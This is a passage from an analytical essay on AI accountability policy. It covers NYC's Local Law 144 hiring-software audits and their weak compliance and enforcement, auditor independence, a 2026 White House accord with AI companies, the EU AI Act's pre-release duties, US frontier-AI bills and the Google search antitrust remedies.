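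The NTIA's eight recommendations include no competition remedies and no bans on uses of AI. The NTIA noted that computing power was concentrated in the largest companies and some elite universities, so it asked Congress to establish a National AI Research Resource, which could provide researchers and evaluators with data and computing power. This might help a university team audit a large model, but it would leave Amazon, Google and Microsoft free to own both the cloud and the models that run on it, an arrangement AI Now wanted to stop.

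### After January 2025

The NTIA had presented its recommendations as a natural continuation of President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Three days later, in a new order, he told officials to review what agencies had done under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with American dominance in AI.

The parts of the programme covering research and the government's own software lasted best. The AI Safety Institute, which the NTIA had asked Congress to fund, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and continued to test models under voluntary agreements with developers. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's guidance on federal agencies' use of AI, but still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before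 using them.

Private companies had no equivalent duty. Congress had not passed a general requirement for independent evaluation of high-risk systems before the administration changed, so the sixth recommendation depended on agencies choosing to use their existing powers. The President had now told those agencies to remove obstacles to AI development.

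## What has happened where audits, prior duties and competition remedies were tried

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. The city was the first government to impose such audits on commercial software, so researchers have closely watched how employers responded.

### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex and race, as in the hiring example, where the ratio for women was 0.70.

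The law sets no minimum for this ratio. Wright and colleagues (2024) point out in *Null Compliance* that it also doesn't tell an employer what to do about a bad result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.70 and change nothing, although federal discrimination law would still apply. The fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day are for failing to audit, publish or notify.

The law also covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same ranking program and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters give more weight to something else. Each employer decides for itself whether its use meets the definition. The vendor, which usually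 holds the data an auditor needs, has no duties under the law.

### What employers published

Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to employers in case the search had missed anything. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

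The study cannot show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because some of them may not have used such a tool or may have decided that theirs was exempt. Others may have sent notices only to applicants, and the students did not apply. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law.

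The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. For a companion study, *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Some thought that many tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

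The risk of lawsuits probably discouraged employers from publishing their audits. A published audit could give rejected applicants the evidence to bring a federal discrimination case, which could cost an employer much more than the maximum of $547,500 a year for one continuous violation. The city could protect employers from lawsuits if they publish, but the audits would then be less useful to rejected applicants.

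Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied a larger collection of audits, and their results look worse for the software. For *Auditing the Audits*, they spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because one low ratio is enough to put an audit in the 53%, and a report can contain dozens of ratios, for each sex, each race and each combination of the two.

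Even a good ratio may mean little, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose the hiring vendor has adjusted its program to shortlist 60 of 200 men and 48 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women whom the program rejected, the women's rate would be 48 out of 250, or 19.2%, and the ratio would fall to 0.64. If all 50 were women whom it shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.31. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation wherever an audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They recognised that the assumption is extreme, and when they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the rest, the figure was 28%.

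An audit that follows the rules can also miss a disparity in software that scores people, because the required measure compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The program in the example could put half the men and half the women above the median, for a perfect ratio of 1.0, while the employer interviews only the top quarter and so picks 60 men and 42 women.

### How the city enforced it

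The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mostly on complaints. But 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was even advised to complain to the employer in question, write Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits.)

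City officials had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence and the data used. All 32 companies came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and all had published something, so the exercise could not catch an employer that had published nothing. The city's reliance on a list put together by a class of students and a civil liberties group also supports AI Now's worry about who does the work under an audit regime.

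The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the agency no power to do so, but the Comptroller thought it did.

Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes an agency with a larger budget, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the FTC. If many more audits appear without a change in the law's wording, that will suggest the agency was a large part of the problem.

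### Was auditing to blame?

Most of the failure came from how this law was drafted and enforced. Employers could exempt themselves, vendors had no obligations to auditors, and the law itself set no consequence for a bad result. Lobbying explains some of this. Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the city's final draft rules and found that civil society groups had often asked the city to remove the word "substantially", because employers could use it to escape the law. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. AI Now had argued that audits distract legislators from stronger measures. In New York, companies also weakened the audit law itself, though they would presumably lobby at least as hard against a ban.

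Auditing was partly responsible for the failure. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the city let auditors decide how to gain access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The results varied. One auditor told Groves and colleagues about a client that had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used applicant scores produced by a random number generator, which cannot show how the software treats real people.

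New York's experience therefore supports AI Now's claim that requiring audits achieves little when no one has to act on the results. It is weaker evidence against audits in general, because the city adopted almost none of the supporting measures that other commenters had recommended to the NTIA, such as a public registry, credentials for auditors and rights of access. It is also unclear whether discrimination in hiring rose or fell, since there are no comparable figures for employers that published nothing. The law did have some effect on conduct. One company told the Cornell team that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York, though whether that helped applicants depends on how fair its recruiters are.

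### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

In New York, auditors cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the tool, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Many of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed had audited companies they already worked with. Some employers had one of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Two interviewees said advising clients paid better than auditing them, which gives an auditor a reason to stay on good terms with clients. In financial auditing, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's law has no such rule, and several auditors welcomed the flexibility. One said a client had to improve its data before a good audit was possible, and that this required working closely together.

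The federal government is now relying on the same arrangement for the most powerful AI models. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

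The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December, the White House published the dates below (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
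| Its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | 31 January 2027 |

These will be second-party audits, since each company hires its own auditor. The companies will also set the internal standards, which are not due until a month after the auditor is hired, so an auditor who starts on time may at first have no agreed standard to check against. Stan points out that no date is set for finishing the work. None of the five commitments in the table covers the auditor's access, publication of the findings or the response to a bad finding. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. For now, a company that broke its commitment by ignoring its auditor would probably not be breaking the law.

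Outside reviewers can still be useful on these terms. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened that monitoring. But OpenAI had agreed to the review, and a company with more to hide might refuse one.

The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from pollution control. Wright and colleagues cite a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and her co-authors published in 2013. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and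 the factories then polluted less.

The experiment supports AI Now's suspicion of auditors who depend on their clients. It supports Data & Society's answer even more strongly, because the reform kept the audits and changed who paid the auditors. The result may not fully apply to AI, because two competent teams could test the same language model and disagree about whether it is dangerous, whereas a second inspector can measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. The White House accord includes none of the Gujarat reforms, and it is too early to say how its auditors will behave.

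### Duties before release

The European Union has gone furthest in turning into law AI Now's idea that companies should have duties to meet before release. Its AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk. Before selling the ranking program in Europe, the vendor would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

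However, the vendor would judge for itself whether it had met these requirements. The Act allows this for hiring software and most other uses on its high-risk list. It requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The vendor would sign a declaration, register the program in an EU database and start selling. A regulator could ask for the documents later, but would not have to approve the program first. For hiring software, European regulators therefore lack the control over market entry that AI Now's study considered the main source of the FDA's power.

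These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Even on the original timetable, they would have applied for only four months, so there is no useful record of whether they make software fairer. The delay lends some support to the trade groups that told the NTIA a mandate was premature because standards were lacking, since a duty before release needs an agreed test just as an audit does. The Act's bans were easier to put into effect. Its ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025 and did not have to wait for a technical standard.

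Bills before the US Congress would go further than the EU in one respect, by letting the government block a dangerous model. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by the publication Transformer, compares three proposals that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department. The proposals differ in how much a company would have to do before releasing a model.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to AI Now's position, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence were inconclusive, the regulator could withhold approval. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would probably have more to prove under it when they want to stop a release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government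 evaluators inside AI companies. The companies would not pay these evaluators, which addresses part of the problem of independence. The bill would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

All three cover only the most advanced models, so they would not affect the vendor of a small hiring program. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act also varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That would reduce the burden on small companies, which start-up lobbyists had complained about, but it might miss a small developer with a dangerous model.

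None of these proposals is law. Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The bills are evidence that some legislators now want regulators to have approval or blocking powers that the NTIA's recommendations had mostly left to agencies' discretion, but they provide no evidence about whether a regulator would use such powers well.

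### The Google search case

The Justice Department's case against Google over internet search is the closest thing to a test of AI Now's structural remedies. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. At first it also wanted Google to give up its stakes in AI companies, but it dropped that demand in March 2025.

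Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome in September 2025. He banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's Gemini AI app, and told Google to share some of its search data with qualified rivals, which could include AI companies. Google can still pay other companies to feature its products.

Generative AI was one of the main reasons for his caution. He thought AI companies were better placed, financially and technologically, to compete with Google than almost any traditional search company had been in decades, and he was reluctant to reshape a market that was already changing. But he included AI products in the remedies so that Google could not use the same kind of contracts to dominate them too.

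This fits poorly with Kak's 2023 view that AI would consolidate the power of a few firms, since a judge who had found a monopoly saw AI as a threat to it. But OpenAI, the best known of Google's new rivals, grew with Microsoft's money and computing power. A company can compete with Google in search while depending on another of the three cloud providers that AI Now wanted to separate from AI. The case was about search, so Mehta did not have to decide whether one company should own both cloud services and AI models.

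The ruling supports doubts that courts will break up large technology companies, although both sides appealed. It leaves open whether a breakup would have worked. The Justice Department filed its case in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out, and by the time Mehta chose the remedies, they had to cover products that barely existed when the case began. This delay is a reason to act earlier, for example by blocking mergers, as AI Now had proposed.
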